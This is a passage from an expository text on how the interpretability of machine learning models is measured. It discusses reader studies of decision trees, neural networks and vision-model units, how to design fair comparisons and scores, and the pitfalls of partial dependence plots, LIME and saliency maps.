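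This conclusion depends on treating the cipher as a display. If the encrypted text were a representation, it would get a very low score, because no change of font or layout would help her read it. The expressiveness boundary gives a reason to call it a display, since someone with the key can recover exactly the same rules.

In another case, an engineer receives a page listing the weights of the alarm's small network. The entry for one hidden unit reads 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a constant of −1. She sees that this unit is active only when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both on, and she soon works out the rule for the whole alarm. The loan officer sees only numbers on the same page. Both have the same display, so the display alone can't explain the difference. The difference is unsurprising on the relational view, and on the dispositional view the weights have different scores for the two readers.

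If the engineer can translate the weights into rules in her head and answer the question within the time limit, then by Bibal's definition the network is interpretable for her through its weights. One could object that she didn't read the weights, and that only the rules are interpretable. But the comparison of representations by ease of inference already takes the reader's skills into account, and translating weights is a skill.

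Erasmus and colleagues would describe her work differently. In their view, a complete list of a network's weights, together with the input, already explains the output, however long the list is. Their example is an 18-layer network that classifies mammograms by breast density. Its output can be calculated from the input, the weights and the rule that the network picks the most probable class. This meets a traditional philosophical standard, on which explaining something means deducing it from laws and particular facts. A more complex network makes the explanation harder to understand, but it is still an explanation.

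They define interpretation as turning an explanation into one that people understand better. The engineer turns an explanation made of weights into one made of rules. Whether she has succeeded depends on who reads the rules, because one person may understand an explanation that another doesn't.

Beisbart and Räz find the distinction between explaining and interpreting rather arbitrary. Computer scientists who try to make a network interpretable want to understand the network and what it does, and they don't seem to have an explanation that they want to improve. Beisbart and Räz therefore prefer to treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms and to define both in terms of understanding. Their usage is closer to how researchers talk, but Erasmus and colleagues' account describes the engineer's case well, since she begins with a complete text and produces a clearer one.

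Real networks can have millions of weights, which no engineer can translate just by reading them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks nevertheless contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. If they are right, someone could write a large network's function, or parts of it, in a more readable form. The network could therefore have a much higher dispositional score than its list of weights, which would remain as hard to read as before.

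### Unlimited time

Bibal and Frénay credit Stefan Rüping with observing that a definition of interpretability has to include time. Without a time limit, one could argue that people can understand any model. The loan officer could condense the truth table into rules, learn how neural networks work, and try every possible key on the encrypted printout. As long as a display expressed the whole function, it wouldn't matter how badly it did so. Beisbart and Räz describe a related idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a computation opaque if it has too many relevant steps for a person to follow in a reasonable time.

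Some differences between functions would remain even then. If someone had chosen the alarm's 64 outputs by tossing a coin, the loan officer could memorize them all, but there would probably be no phrase like "both sensors on any one door" for her to discover, so she would still have to recall each case separately. If she instead had only a second to look at the page, almost everything would depend on the layout. Which layer seems to matter most therefore depends partly on how much time the reader has.

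Räz's account of linear models shows how much understanding a model can depend on the function itself. Anyone who knows how a linear model responds to changes at one point knows how it responds everywhere. This inference doesn't work for trees, because a tree's prediction in one region of inputs gives no information about its predictions elsewhere. To understand a tree, a person has to start with how it divides up the possible inputs and then look at the prediction for each region.

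Räz also points out that people can easily picture a linear model as a line or a plane only if it has one or two inputs. He finds it implausible that this makes a model with more inputs completely uninterpretable. Someone who thinks interpretability belongs to displays could reply that the written formula is a display too. But the formula lets readers reason from one point to all the others only because the function is linear. No layout would make that inference valid for a tree with several different predictions.

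He gives form a larger role in trees, whose interpretability he considers closely tied to their representation because the sequence of splits gives each region a simple description. The drawing of the tree then helps people see how the regions fit together, even when there are too many inputs to plot the function itself. He thinks people generally grasp a function through its form, then use pictures or other informal reasoning to understand parts of it. With a generalized additive model, for example, they start with the formula and then look at the curves.

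### Displays with missing or false facts

Suppose somebody explains a neural network with a small decision tree that gives the same output in 95% of cases. Readers answer questions about the tree quickly and correctly, and do far better than they would with a page of weights. The tree may be an excellent display of a different model, but it fails the test of expressiveness as a display of the network, because its output differs from the network's in the other 5% of cases.

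This case is a serious problem for the view that researchers can compare only displays. A page that read "approve everyone" would be even easier to understand than the tree. Rüping, quoted by Bibal and Frénay, made a similar point about models, that one can always produce a trivial model that is easy to understand but has no connection to the data. To rule out the page, someone has to check whether the bank's model approves everyone. Comparing displays as explanations of a model therefore requires checking them against the model.

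The approximate tree can still be useful. Erasmus and colleagues distinguish approximative from isomorphic interpretations, and the tree would presumably be approximative. Beisbart and Räz discuss the dilemma that an entirely accurate explanation of a large network may be too complicated for anyone to use, while a simpler one is partly false. They suggest that explanations should have to be true, but that people can still gain some understanding from a simplified model, perhaps without believing anything false if they know where it goes wrong. A loan officer who knows which applicants the tree gets wrong understands something about the network. If she thinks the tree is the network, she will be wrong about those applicants even if she reads the drawing correctly.

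Other displays are accurate but incomplete. Krause and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk from medical records. Their program plots the average predicted risk at each level of blood glucose, keeping every patient's other values unchanged. The curve dips sharply around the average glucose level, though one would expect risk to rise with glucose. Many patients had no glucose measurement, and their records had been filled in with the average, which did not reflect their health. An analyst can find this fault in the model from the curve, without seeing how the model works inside.

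Krause and colleagues use examples like this to distinguish how *transparent* a model is from how *interpretable* a representation of it is. Their "representations" include plots based only on a model's inputs and outputs, so a completely opaque model can have an interpretable representation. They conclude that people may not have to give up accuracy to get interpretability. But the glucose curve is an average, so even an analyst who reads it correctly may be wrong about what the model predicts for a particular patient.

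## Comparing learning systems through readers

A bank choosing between two learning systems may want to know which one its loan officers will understand better. Suppose a researcher shows some officers a tree from system A and others a page of rules from system B, and the officers with the tree answer more questions correctly. She can't yet conclude that A is more interpretable, because the two groups saw functions that differed in themselves, in their form and in their display, and any of these differences could explain the result.

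### What the claim can mean

The claim that A is more interpretable than B could be about the functions the two systems learn. A may tend to learn functions with fewer inputs or weaker interactions, which people understand better however they are written. To test this, the researcher has to show readers models from both systems in the same form and display. If readers still understand A's models better when she repeats the test with other forms and displays, the functions are the likely reason.

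The claim could also cover the forms of the models. The trees that A produces may be easier to follow than the weighted sums that B produces, and perhaps nobody intends to rewrite either. Each model then keeps its own form, but the researcher still has to make sure she isn't comparing a good drawing with a bad one, which she can do by testing several competent displays of each model.

The claim could also be about two products. Learning software usually comes with a standard way of showing its models, as Orange does with its coloured trees. If the bank will use the software as it comes, comparing A's tree with B's page of rules is the right test. But the result may become outdated when either company redesigns its display, even if the models stay the same.

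All of these tests need several models from each system, because a single model may not be typical of the system that produced it.

### A thousand readers and three kinds of model

Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, compared decision trees, small neural networks and logistic regression, a linear model that converts its sum into a probability. They recruited 1,000 people online and showed each person one model of each kind. Participants worked out the model's output for one input, then for a slightly different one. The table gives the results for the 930 people who solved a simple addition problem and said they had answered as well as they could.

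| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time on each input and 25% of the time on both. With the neural networks, answers for the changed input were not significantly better than guessing.

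Participants saw the trees as branching diagrams. For the other two kinds of model, they filled in worksheets, multiplying each input by a weight, adding the results and putting the total into a formula. The neural network worksheets repeated the multiplying and adding for every unit, with a page for each layer. Friedler and colleagues tried to show each model's calculations without elaborating on them, and note that their results apply to the models and these representations together, not to the models alone.

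Differences between the models' functions probably mattered least. The researchers generated the data from simple rules, and every model classified at least 99% of the test cases correctly, so any two models trained on the same data agreed on at least 98% of those cases. Most of the trees' advantage must have come from their form, their display or both, and the experiment can't separate these. Logistic regression and the neural networks had the same style of worksheet. People's results with the two didn't differ significantly on the original input, but people did better with logistic regression on the changed input.

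As with a screen that calculates the output, someone could fill in every worksheet correctly without any idea which inputs matter.

Friedler and colleagues also used the same readers to test a heuristic measure, the number of operations a computer performs to run the model on a given input. In their example tree, reaching a leaf five levels down takes 17 operations, and reaching one ten levels down takes 32. As the count rose, readers took longer and were less likely to get both answers right. Unlike a count of nodes, this measure gives trees and neural networks a common unit. But it counts the steps in one way of computing the function, so rewriting a model can change its score.

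### When the display decides the winner

A study can go wrong when it gives each system its own display. Suppose, for example, that researchers show models from systems A and B both as text and as a graphic to four groups of similar readers, and record the share of correct answers.

| System | Text | Graphic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 85% | 72.5% |
| B | 70% | 75% | 72.5% |

If the researchers had shown only A's graphic and B's text, A would have won by 15 points, but B would have won by 15 if they had shown only A's text and B's graphic. Giving both systems the same display doesn't settle the comparison either, since B wins by 10 points on text and A wins by 10 on graphics.

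Averaging produces a tie only because it gives the two displays equal weight. If a share *t* of the bank's officers will read text, the expected score is 85 − 25*t* for A and 75 − 5*t* for B, so A is ahead whenever *t* is less than half. A bank that gives every officer a printed page of rules needs only the text scores, which are 60 for A and 70 for B.

If we compare each system's best display, A wins with 85% to B's 75%. This assumes that the bank knows which display is best and will use it, and that nobody could design a much better one for B. A cautious regulator who can't control how banks show their models might compare the worst displays instead, and prefer B, which scores 70% against A's 60%. The right rule depends on who will choose the display and how much they know.

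The graphic adds 25 points for A but only five for B. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the display depends on the system. Researchers can't see it if they give each system a single score, and they need enough readers to detect it. A ten-point difference between two groups could easily be due to chance with 100 people in each group, but would be hard to attribute to chance with 400.

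### Choosing a design

The most direct way to compare functions is to write both systems' models in the same form, such as decision tables with the same layout. But a form can favour one system. For example, a linear model usually looks needlessly complicated as a tree, and if the researchers approximate it with a smaller tree, readers are no longer learning about the original function.

Researchers can instead give each system the best display they can find for it. This works well for comparing products, but one system may win because its display had a better designer. A fair comparison would give both designers the same time and budget. It would also use new readers for the final test, because the highest score in a trial was probably a little high by chance.

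A full crossing shows every model in every form and display. It is the only one of these designs that can reveal whether the effect of a form or display differs between systems, but it needs many readers. Two systems, three forms and two displays make 12 combinations, which at 100 readers each would take 1,200 people. Asking each person to read several combinations would reduce that number, but people may do better on later ones because of what they learned from earlier ones. Some combinations may also be impossible, since nobody can print a large neural network as a short set of rules.

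Bibal and Frénay, drawing on Weihs and Sondhauss's *Combining Mental Fit and Data Fit for Classification Rule Selection* (2003), propose a method that avoids comparing the interpretability of systems. Readers first help to choose the form, and then the systems are compared on accuracy alone.

This saves much testing, but it assumes that the best form is the same for every model. In the invented example, the same two steps would lead the bank to choose the graphic, which averages 80% against 65% for text. If B's model then predicted repayment slightly better than A's, the bank would choose B, even though its officers' share of correct answers would be ten percentage points higher with A. To avoid this, the bank could test the few most accurate models with readers again before making a final choice.

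### Nine vision networks and two kinds of picture

Experiments on neural networks that classify images come close to a full crossing. They concern single *units*, usually the separate output channels of a layer. Each unit becomes active when certain patterns appear in an image, and researchers hope to learn what its activity stands for. The experiments therefore test people's understanding of internal representations, rather than of the function from an image to the network's final answer.

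In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) varied the display but used the same network throughout, an image classifier called GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images that made a unit strongly or weakly active, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made by a program that repeatedly adjusts an image to increase the unit's activity.

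In the first experiment, with ten participants, people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds sooner. A second experiment, with 23 people, gave the same ranking and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. With one reference image instead of nine, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images.

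Borowski and colleagues included the photographs as a simple baseline and didn't expect them to work best. The photographs' advantage may come partly from the test itself, since the questions also used photographs. Someone can match one striped cat to another without working out whether the unit responds to stripes or to cats. The researchers had a good reason to use photographs in the questions, because people in practice need to understand how networks handle natural images, but this choice limits the result to that use.

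*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compares nine networks using the same task. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people, and about 76,000 of those answers passed their quality checks.

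With photographs, people scored about 80% on every network, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, although the newest designs classified images much more accurately. With synthetic images, people did significantly better on a network trained to resist small, deliberate image changes meant to fool a classifier than on any other network except GoogLeNet. From photographs alone, researchers would probably have concluded that this kind of training makes no difference to how well people understand the units.

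As in the invented example, the comparison between networks depends on the display, though people did better with photographs than with synthetic images on every network. With synthetic images, people did worse on the networks that classified images more accurately, but with photographs there was no such relationship.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested two of the networks only with photographs because these were vision transformers, a newer design for which there was no generally accepted way of making synthetic images.

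Zimmermann and colleagues also had to decide what counted as the same display for different networks. Other researchers had developed the program for making synthetic images mainly on GoogLeNet, so using identical settings everywhere might have favoured that network. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each network so that the images would activate its units to a comparable degree. A researcher who compares learning systems may therefore have to choose between giving them displays with the same settings and giving them displays of the same quality. The same choice comes up with trees, because a font size that suits a small tree might make a large one unreadable.

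The scores also depend heavily on the question. In the main experiment, the two photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activity. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and fell nearly to chance when they were synthetic images. People had learned what the most extreme images looked like, but not much about how the unit behaves otherwise. The units that were easiest in the main experiment didn't necessarily stay easy in the harder tests.

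Zimmermann and colleagues concede that these networks might already be interpretable and that nobody has yet found the best way to explain them. On the dispositional view, the networks' scores are lower bounds, so a new network could score low because good displays for it are lacking. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that they used the two best and most common methods available. This supports the practical conclusion that larger networks had not become easier to understand with the tools people had. It gives weaker support to a conclusion about the networks themselves.

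### What to ask readers

The questions in these studies have right answers, but there are other ways to test a reader. Bibal, Dumas and Frénay (2019), in *User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning*, list six tasks proposed by Piltaver and colleagues, who used them in their own study of trees. For a loan officer reading a credit model, they might look like this:

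| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Classify | Find the model's decision for an applicant |
| Explain | Say which answers would have to change for the decision to change |
| Validate | Check whether the model agrees with a statement about applicants |
| Discover | Find an unusual property of the applicants it rejects |
| Rate | Give the model a score for how easy it is to understand |
| Compare | Choose the easier of two models |

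The ranking of two systems can change with the task, just as the best form of the alarm depended on the question. A study that uses only the classify task supports a claim about finding outputs but not about explaining them.

Bibal and colleagues describe three kinds of measurement that researchers can combine: readers' errors, time and opinions. Time is especially useful when there is no agreed right answer, as with a system that sorts customers into groups nobody defined in advance. But readers can be more accurate with one system and faster with another. Suppose they answer 85% of questions correctly with system A, taking 40 seconds each, and 80% with system B, taking 20 seconds each. In ten minutes, a reader using A gets about 13 answers right and two wrong, while a reader using B gets 24 right and six wrong. Which system is better depends on how much a mistake costs the bank.

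Accuracy also needs adjusting for guesses. If people know the answer to a share *k* of two-choice questions and guess the rest, they will get *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 right, so *k* is twice the accuracy minus one. Friedler and colleagues' participants scored 77% on the original inputs with trees and 60% with neural networks, so by this estimate they knew the answer for 54% and 20%, a much larger difference. The adjustment assumes that people either know an answer or have no idea, which is rarely quite true, but it helps when comparing studies that offer different numbers of choices.

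A task can also be too easy to show a difference between displays, because people do well with all of them. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) describes a preregistered study in which people judged whether a vision model relied on attributes such as an animal's colour or the background. The researchers first ran a separate study with 50 people to check that a simple baseline left room for improvement, then compared two explanation techniques with that baseline on 240 people.

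The number of readers should depend on the purpose. Bibal and colleagues cite a finding by Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer that five users can identify 85% of the usability problems in a design. Five loan officers may therefore be enough to show a designer that the labels on a tree are confusing, but they would not be enough to decide whether A's models are five points better than B's.

Readers also need to resemble the people who will use the model. Bibal and colleagues defend using students in some experiments, because students have similar backgrounds and researchers know what they have been taught. This makes a difference between systems easier to detect, but no more likely to hold for a credit analyst with 20 years' experience.

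### Real tasks and substitutes

Bibal and colleagues explain that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation in 2017. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests people on the real task, such as loan officers deciding on applications. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses a simplified task, such as working out a model's output. *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a heuristic measure and no readers. Doshi-Velez and Kim also insisted that a research claim should match the kind of evaluation behind it.

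Most experiments that compare forms or displays are human-grounded, which makes them cheaper and makes it easier to give every reader the same questions. But success at a simplified task may not carry over to the real one. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) give this warning in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, and apply it to people's opinions as well.

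In the apartment experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing the two-feature model's formula helped people predict its prices, but seeing coefficients made people worse at catching a mistake. A researcher who had tested only prediction would have recommended showing the formula.

*What can AI do for me* (2018) measures explanations by their usefulness in a game that people play together with a computer. Highlighting relevant words helped players more than listing the computer's guesses. The paper also suggests letting a program adjust the display, including the font size, and keep the changes that improve players' results. But a change might improve results by leading players to follow good advice without understanding it.

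Testing people on a real task is not always a better measure of interpretability than asking them questions about the model. A loan officer's decisions depend on her own knowledge, how much she trusts the model and whether the model is right. If A's model is more accurate than B's, officers may make better decisions with A's even if they understand neither. The real task is the right test for a bank that wants better decisions, but a researcher who wants to know what the officers understand also needs to ask them about the model.

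### Turning choices into scores

Reader studies can produce numerical scores for interpretability as well as rankings, so a researcher who wants a number does not have to compute one from the model. Accuracy and time are already numbers, and a series of simple choices between two models can also give a numerical score.

A common method gives each model a score *s* and assumes that the probability of a reader choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

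*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*_A − *s*_B))).

If 30 out of 40 readers find A easier to understand, the odds are 30 to 10, or three to one. The estimated difference in scores is the natural logarithm of three, about 1.1. With only 40 readers, this estimate is uncertain. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.8, which means that between about 59% and 86% of similar readers might find A easier.

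Researchers can also check the method's predictions. Suppose 24 of 40 readers prefer B to a third model, C, odds of 1.5 to one. Since the odds for A over B are 3 to one, the odds for A over C should be 3 × 1.5, or 4.5 to one, and about 33 of 40 readers should prefer A to C. If only half of them do, no single set of scores fits these readers' choices, perhaps because they judge different pairs by different standards.

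The scores measure how consistently people choose one model, not how much better they understand it. If all 40 readers found model A slightly clearer, the estimated difference would be infinite. If readers were evenly split, as they were over Piltaver and colleagues' binary and three-way trees, the estimate would be close to zero, however strong their preferences.

A score also doesn't separate the effects of systems from those of displays. If readers compare A's graphic with B's text, the difference of 1.1 applies only to those two pages. To separate the effects, researchers would have to include other combinations and estimate how much the system, the form and the display each contribute. Even then, the result can depend on the scale. A and B tie in the invented example when their scores are averaged as percentages, but when the percentages are converted to log odds, A averages 1.07 and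 B 0.97.

*Learning Interpretability for Visualizations using Adapted Cox Models through a User Experiment* (Bibal and Frénay, 2016) uses choices of this kind to build a score that works for displays no reader has seen. Bibal and Frénay adapted the Cox model, which medical researchers use to study survival times. They replaced *s* with a weighted sum of measures computed from each display, and found the weights that best fit readers' choices. This combines a heuristic with a reader study, as they had called for in their one-page abstract.

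The displays were plots of handwritten digit images made by t-SNE, a method that places complicated data on a flat page so that similar items end up close together. Forty first-year students saw pairs of plots and either chose the one in which they better understood "how the computer had positioned the numbers" or said they had no preference. Bibal and Frénay used 30 choices from each of 30 students, repeatedly fitting the model to the choices of two thirds of these students and testing it on the rest.

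| Basis for predicting the choice | Agreement with students |
|---|---|
| Number of different digits in the plot | 63.6% |
| Best measure of how well the plot separates the digits | 68.5% |
| How well the plot keeps similar images close together | 71.5% |
| Weighted combination of measures | 76.4% |

Guessing would agree with the students about half the time. In interviews, students confirmed that they looked for well-separated groups, but the best single predictor was how well the plot preserved the similarities in the original data, which nobody could have checked by eye. Perhaps plots that distort the data also look confusing in ways that people notice but don't describe.

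Some choices had little to do with the data. Two students chose a plot because its groups of ones, twos, threes and fours were arranged like a clock. Bibal and Frénay assume that choosing a plot means understanding it, and they did not test the students' understanding with questions about the plots. The experiment shows that researchers can quantify preferences between displays. Its results apply less to classifiers, because a t-SNE plot has no separate decision rule that someone could rewrite in another form.

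*Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data for classification* (2012) had earlier used a similar approach on other projections of data. It fitted a linear combination of automatic measures to people's responses to scatter plots. The combination accounted for 86% of the variation in responses overall, but only 57% for data about olive oils. A formula fitted to readers' responses may therefore need refitting with new readers when the subject of the data changes.

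Zimmermann and colleagues hope for something similar with neural networks. They estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000, so they published the answers they had collected from people so that others could use them to develop an automatic measure. In their own first attempts, they checked whether units are easier to understand if they respond to one small part of an image or if they are rarely active, and found no reliable relationship in either case.

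### Scoring what the inputs mean

Scores from readers can also cover whether people understand the inputs, which node counts leave out. A short explanation that a loan application failed because of "low character" doesn't help the applicant much if she doesn't know how the bank measures character. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a questionnaire that scores each input separately.

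They revised items from earlier questionnaires with the help of experts, focus groups and a pilot study. They then asked 1,440 people to rate three inputs each, out of nine from medicine, lending and hiring. They used half of the ratings to choose the final items and the other half to check that the items still grouped together in the same way. The final list has eight statements for numerical inputs and nine for categorical inputs, each rated from 1 to 5.

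The statements form two groups. The first is about the input and how it is measured, such as "I know what this feature measures." The second is about how the input relates to the outcome, including whether it is fair for the input to influence the decision. In Martens and colleagues' terms, the second group is closer to justifiability than to comprehensibility. An applicant may know exactly what a postcode is and still object to a bank using it. For numerical inputs, the two groups of ratings are only moderately correlated (0.48), so averaging them into one score can hide which problem an input has.

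The ratings are also people's own judgements of their understanding. The statistical checks show that people answer related statements consistently, but someone could still give a high rating for "total cholesterol" without being able to say what a reading of 240 means.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used the scale in *Improving Explanations* to choose inputs before training. The two tasks were to predict which customers would leave a phone company and to predict from medical measurements whether someone smokes. After removing incomplete and very fast responses, the researchers converted ratings from 54 people into a score from 1 to 5 for each input, with lower scores for inputs that people understood better. A program then selected the ten most predictive inputs and kept the five with the lowest scores. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on the five most predictive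 inputs.

| Task and model | Accuracy, most predictive inputs | Accuracy, most understandable of the ten | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone customers, decision tree | 74.6% | 73.1% | 2.15 to 1.84 |
| Phone customers, random forest | 75.1% | 75.3% | 2.06 to 1.76 |
| Smoking, decision tree | 76.1% | 75.6% | 2.56 to 2.20 |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.7% | 75.5% | 2.56 to 2.20 |

The lower cost was expected, because choosing the five lowest-cost inputs can't increase the average as long as the five most predictive inputs are among the ten. The informative result is the loss of accuracy, which was at most 1.5 points. Accuracy narrows the choice before readers' ratings do, which reverses the order based on Weihs and Sondhauss's work.

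Some of the ratings were surprising. People found "hearing (left)" the hardest of the medical inputs, probably because they didn't know the scale on which it was measured. The hardest of the phone company's inputs was "partner". Rossberg and colleagues suggest giving people a key to the values in future. A clearer label might therefore have changed the ratings, and so changed which inputs the program selected and what function it learned. In this procedure, a decision about display can affect the model itself.

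Familiar inputs didn't always produce clear explanations either. To train the models, the researchers had split each phone contract into yes-or-no inputs, such as whether it was month-to-month. One explanation therefore describes a customer's contract as both "not Month-to-month" and two years long. Readers know what a contract is, but the format of the model's inputs makes the explanation awkward.

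Rossberg and colleagues judged the new explanations more understandable at face value and left testing them on readers for later. Until someone does, the scale has the opposite limitation to a count of nodes, because it ignores the size of a tree. A tree with ten thousand nodes would get an excellent score if it used only age and income, although no loan officer could follow it.

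## What displays of a single model cannot show

Suppose the bank keeps its credit model and tests four displays of it on loan officers. With one display, officers answer questions faster, make fewer mistakes and say they like it better. If every display expresses the whole model, as all four of Yuan and colleagues' layouts expressed the same 18 rules, the bank has learned which display to use for similar officers with similar questions.

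Many displays of learned models leave something out, so a reader can understand the display perfectly and still be wrong about the model. A bank that compares displays of only one model doesn't know whether the same display would do best with next year's model. And if the bank chose the display by asking its officers which they liked, it may have chosen the most convincing one, which may not be the most accurate.

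### Two flat lines

The curve of risk against blood glucose that Krause and colleagues used to find a fault in a medical model is a *partial dependence plot*. To draw one for a feature *f*, a program changes *f* to the same value *v* in every row of the data, leaves the other features alone, and averages the model's predictions:

pdp(*v*) = (1/*N*) Σ pred(*xᵢ*), with feature *f* of every row *xᵢ* set to *v*.

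*N* is the number of rows. The program repeats this for each value *v* and joins the results into a curve.

Suppose a model computes the *exclusive-or* of two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the four combinations of inputs are equally common.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output | Output with *x*₁ set to 0 | Output with *x*₁ set to 1 |
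|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The plots for *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both flat lines at 0.5. A model that always outputs 0.5 has the same two plots. Neither input has any effect in that model, whereas changing either input in the exclusive-or model always reverses the output.

These plots would probably do very well in a study of readers, because almost anyone can read a flat line. People would correctly report the average prediction when *x*₁ is 1, but many would also wrongly say that *x*₁ doesn't affect the model's predictions.

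Less contrived functions have the same problem. If the alarm's six sensors are each on half the time, the plot for every sensor rises from 7/16 to 23/32. After the electrician mixes up the wires, each sensor still has one partner, so all six plots stay the same. The original and rewired alarms give different results in 18 of the 64 cases, but a guard couldn't tell from the plots which alarm she had.

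A more detailed display can distinguish these models. If the program draws one line per case instead of the average, half the lines for exclusive-or rise from 0 to 1 and the other half fall from 1 to 0. For the alarm, a designer could plot two sensors together. With *x*₁ and *x*₂ both on, the original alarm always sounds, while the rewired one sounds in 13 of 16 cases. But plots of two inputs also fail for a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1, because the average over the third input is 0.5 whatever values the other two have.

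Partial dependence also has the opposite fault, because one model can have very different plots. Suppose two branches of the bank use the exclusive-or model. At the first branch, *x*₂ is 1 for 30% of applicants, so the plot for *x*₁ rises from 0.3 to 0.7. At the second, *x*₂ is 1 for 70% of applicants, so the plot falls from 0.7 to 0.3. An officer at the first branch would conclude that a high *x*₁ helps an applicant, and her colleague at the second that it hurts. A manager might want to know about this difference, but it comes from the branches' applicants and not from the model, which is the same at both.

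A faithful display should change when the model changes in a way that matters to the reader, and stay the same when only something irrelevant changes. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes tests for both requirements, neither of which needs a reader. In one, researchers scramble the model's parameters and check that the explanation changes. In another, they shift the inputs in a way designed to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so any change in the explanation is unwanted.

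### One photograph, several explanations

LIME explains a prediction by training a small readable model on similar cases, which it has to describe in terms that people understand. Nobody could use an explanation that gave a separate weight to every pixel of a photograph, so LIME cuts the photograph into segments, makes copies with some segments hidden, and estimates how much each segment contributes to the prediction. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, examine how much the explanation depends on such choices. Their "interpretable representation" is the list of segments that are present or hidden, so it is a description of the input, not a form of the model.

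An image classifier can't accept a photograph with a hole in it, so a program that hides segments has to paint over them. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that a classifier labelled as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 84%, cut it into 11 segments and painted over all but one.

| Paint | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Each segment's own average colour | 78% |
| A different random colour for each segment | 56% |
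| Black | 15% |

Painting over ten segments with average colours barely affects the classifier, because the photograph looks blurred but still recognisable. For the same classifier and photograph, an explanation based on average colours would probably give most segments little credit, and one based on black paint would give them more.

Sokol and Flach then tested 11 ways of choosing colours on a large set of photographs, each cut into 5 to 40 segments. Average colours, which LIME uses by default, hid less information than any other choice. Their disadvantage grew with the number of segments, because a small patch of a photograph is often nearly one colour already. The other ten choices gave very similar results, so on average it hardly matters whether a designer picks black or pink.

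This casts some doubt on a well-known demonstration in which LIME explained a classifier that distinguished wolves from Eskimo dogs partly by the snow in the background. A patch of snow painted over with its average colour, off-white, still looks like snow. If Sokol and Flach are right, LIME would therefore tend to understate the influence of snow, which is a reason to doubt the size of the effect but not its existence.

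Explanations of tabular data depend on similar choices. LIME divides a numerical feature into ranges and fits a linear model, whose weights depend on how many of the sampled cases fall into each range. For exclusive-or with independent inputs, the weight of *x*₁ is 1 − 2*q*, where *q* is the share of sampled cases in which *x*₂ is 1. A sample with *q* = 0.3 gives a weight of +0.4, one with *q* = 0.7 gives −0.4, and a balanced sample gives zero. Someone could choose the sample to make an input look harmless, and Sokol and Flach warn that malicious designers might do so.

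To fix this, they suggest choosing the ranges with a decision tree, so that cases in the same range get similar predictions. On four public datasets, the tree needed far fewer groups than LIME's usual method to separate the cases equally well. They used the recorded answers instead of a model's predictions, so the experiment tests the ranges rather than complete explanations.

Synthetic images of what activates a unit in a neural network, like those Borowski and colleagues showed their participants, also depend on a designer's preferences. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, points out that searching only for the image with the strongest effect on a unit often produces meaningless noise. Designers therefore make the program favour images that look natural. The result reflects both the network and the designer's idea of a natural image,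 and a reader can't tell which part comes from which.

Offert's example is a network that Yahoo trained to detect pornography. The artist and researcher Gabriel Goh generated the images that the network rated least pornographic, and they looked like hills and streams. Goh thought this was probably because the training data included landscapes as examples of acceptable pictures. The images may show little more than what the network's trainers happened to collect, though a reader could take them as evidence of what the network counts as the opposite of pornography. Offert recommends showing many images of a unit instead of one. He argues for this but doesn't test it with an experiment, and many images made with the same preferences could still share the same bias.

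### Maps of a network with random weights

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's prediction. In the simplest kind, the gradient map, each pixel's brightness shows how much a small change in that pixel would change the output. Guided backpropagation is similar but discards negative values during the calculation, which gives cleaner pictures.

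In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They took a trained image classifier, Inception v3, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting nearest the output. By the end, the network had the same architecture but had lost everything it had learned. They repeated the test with smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes.

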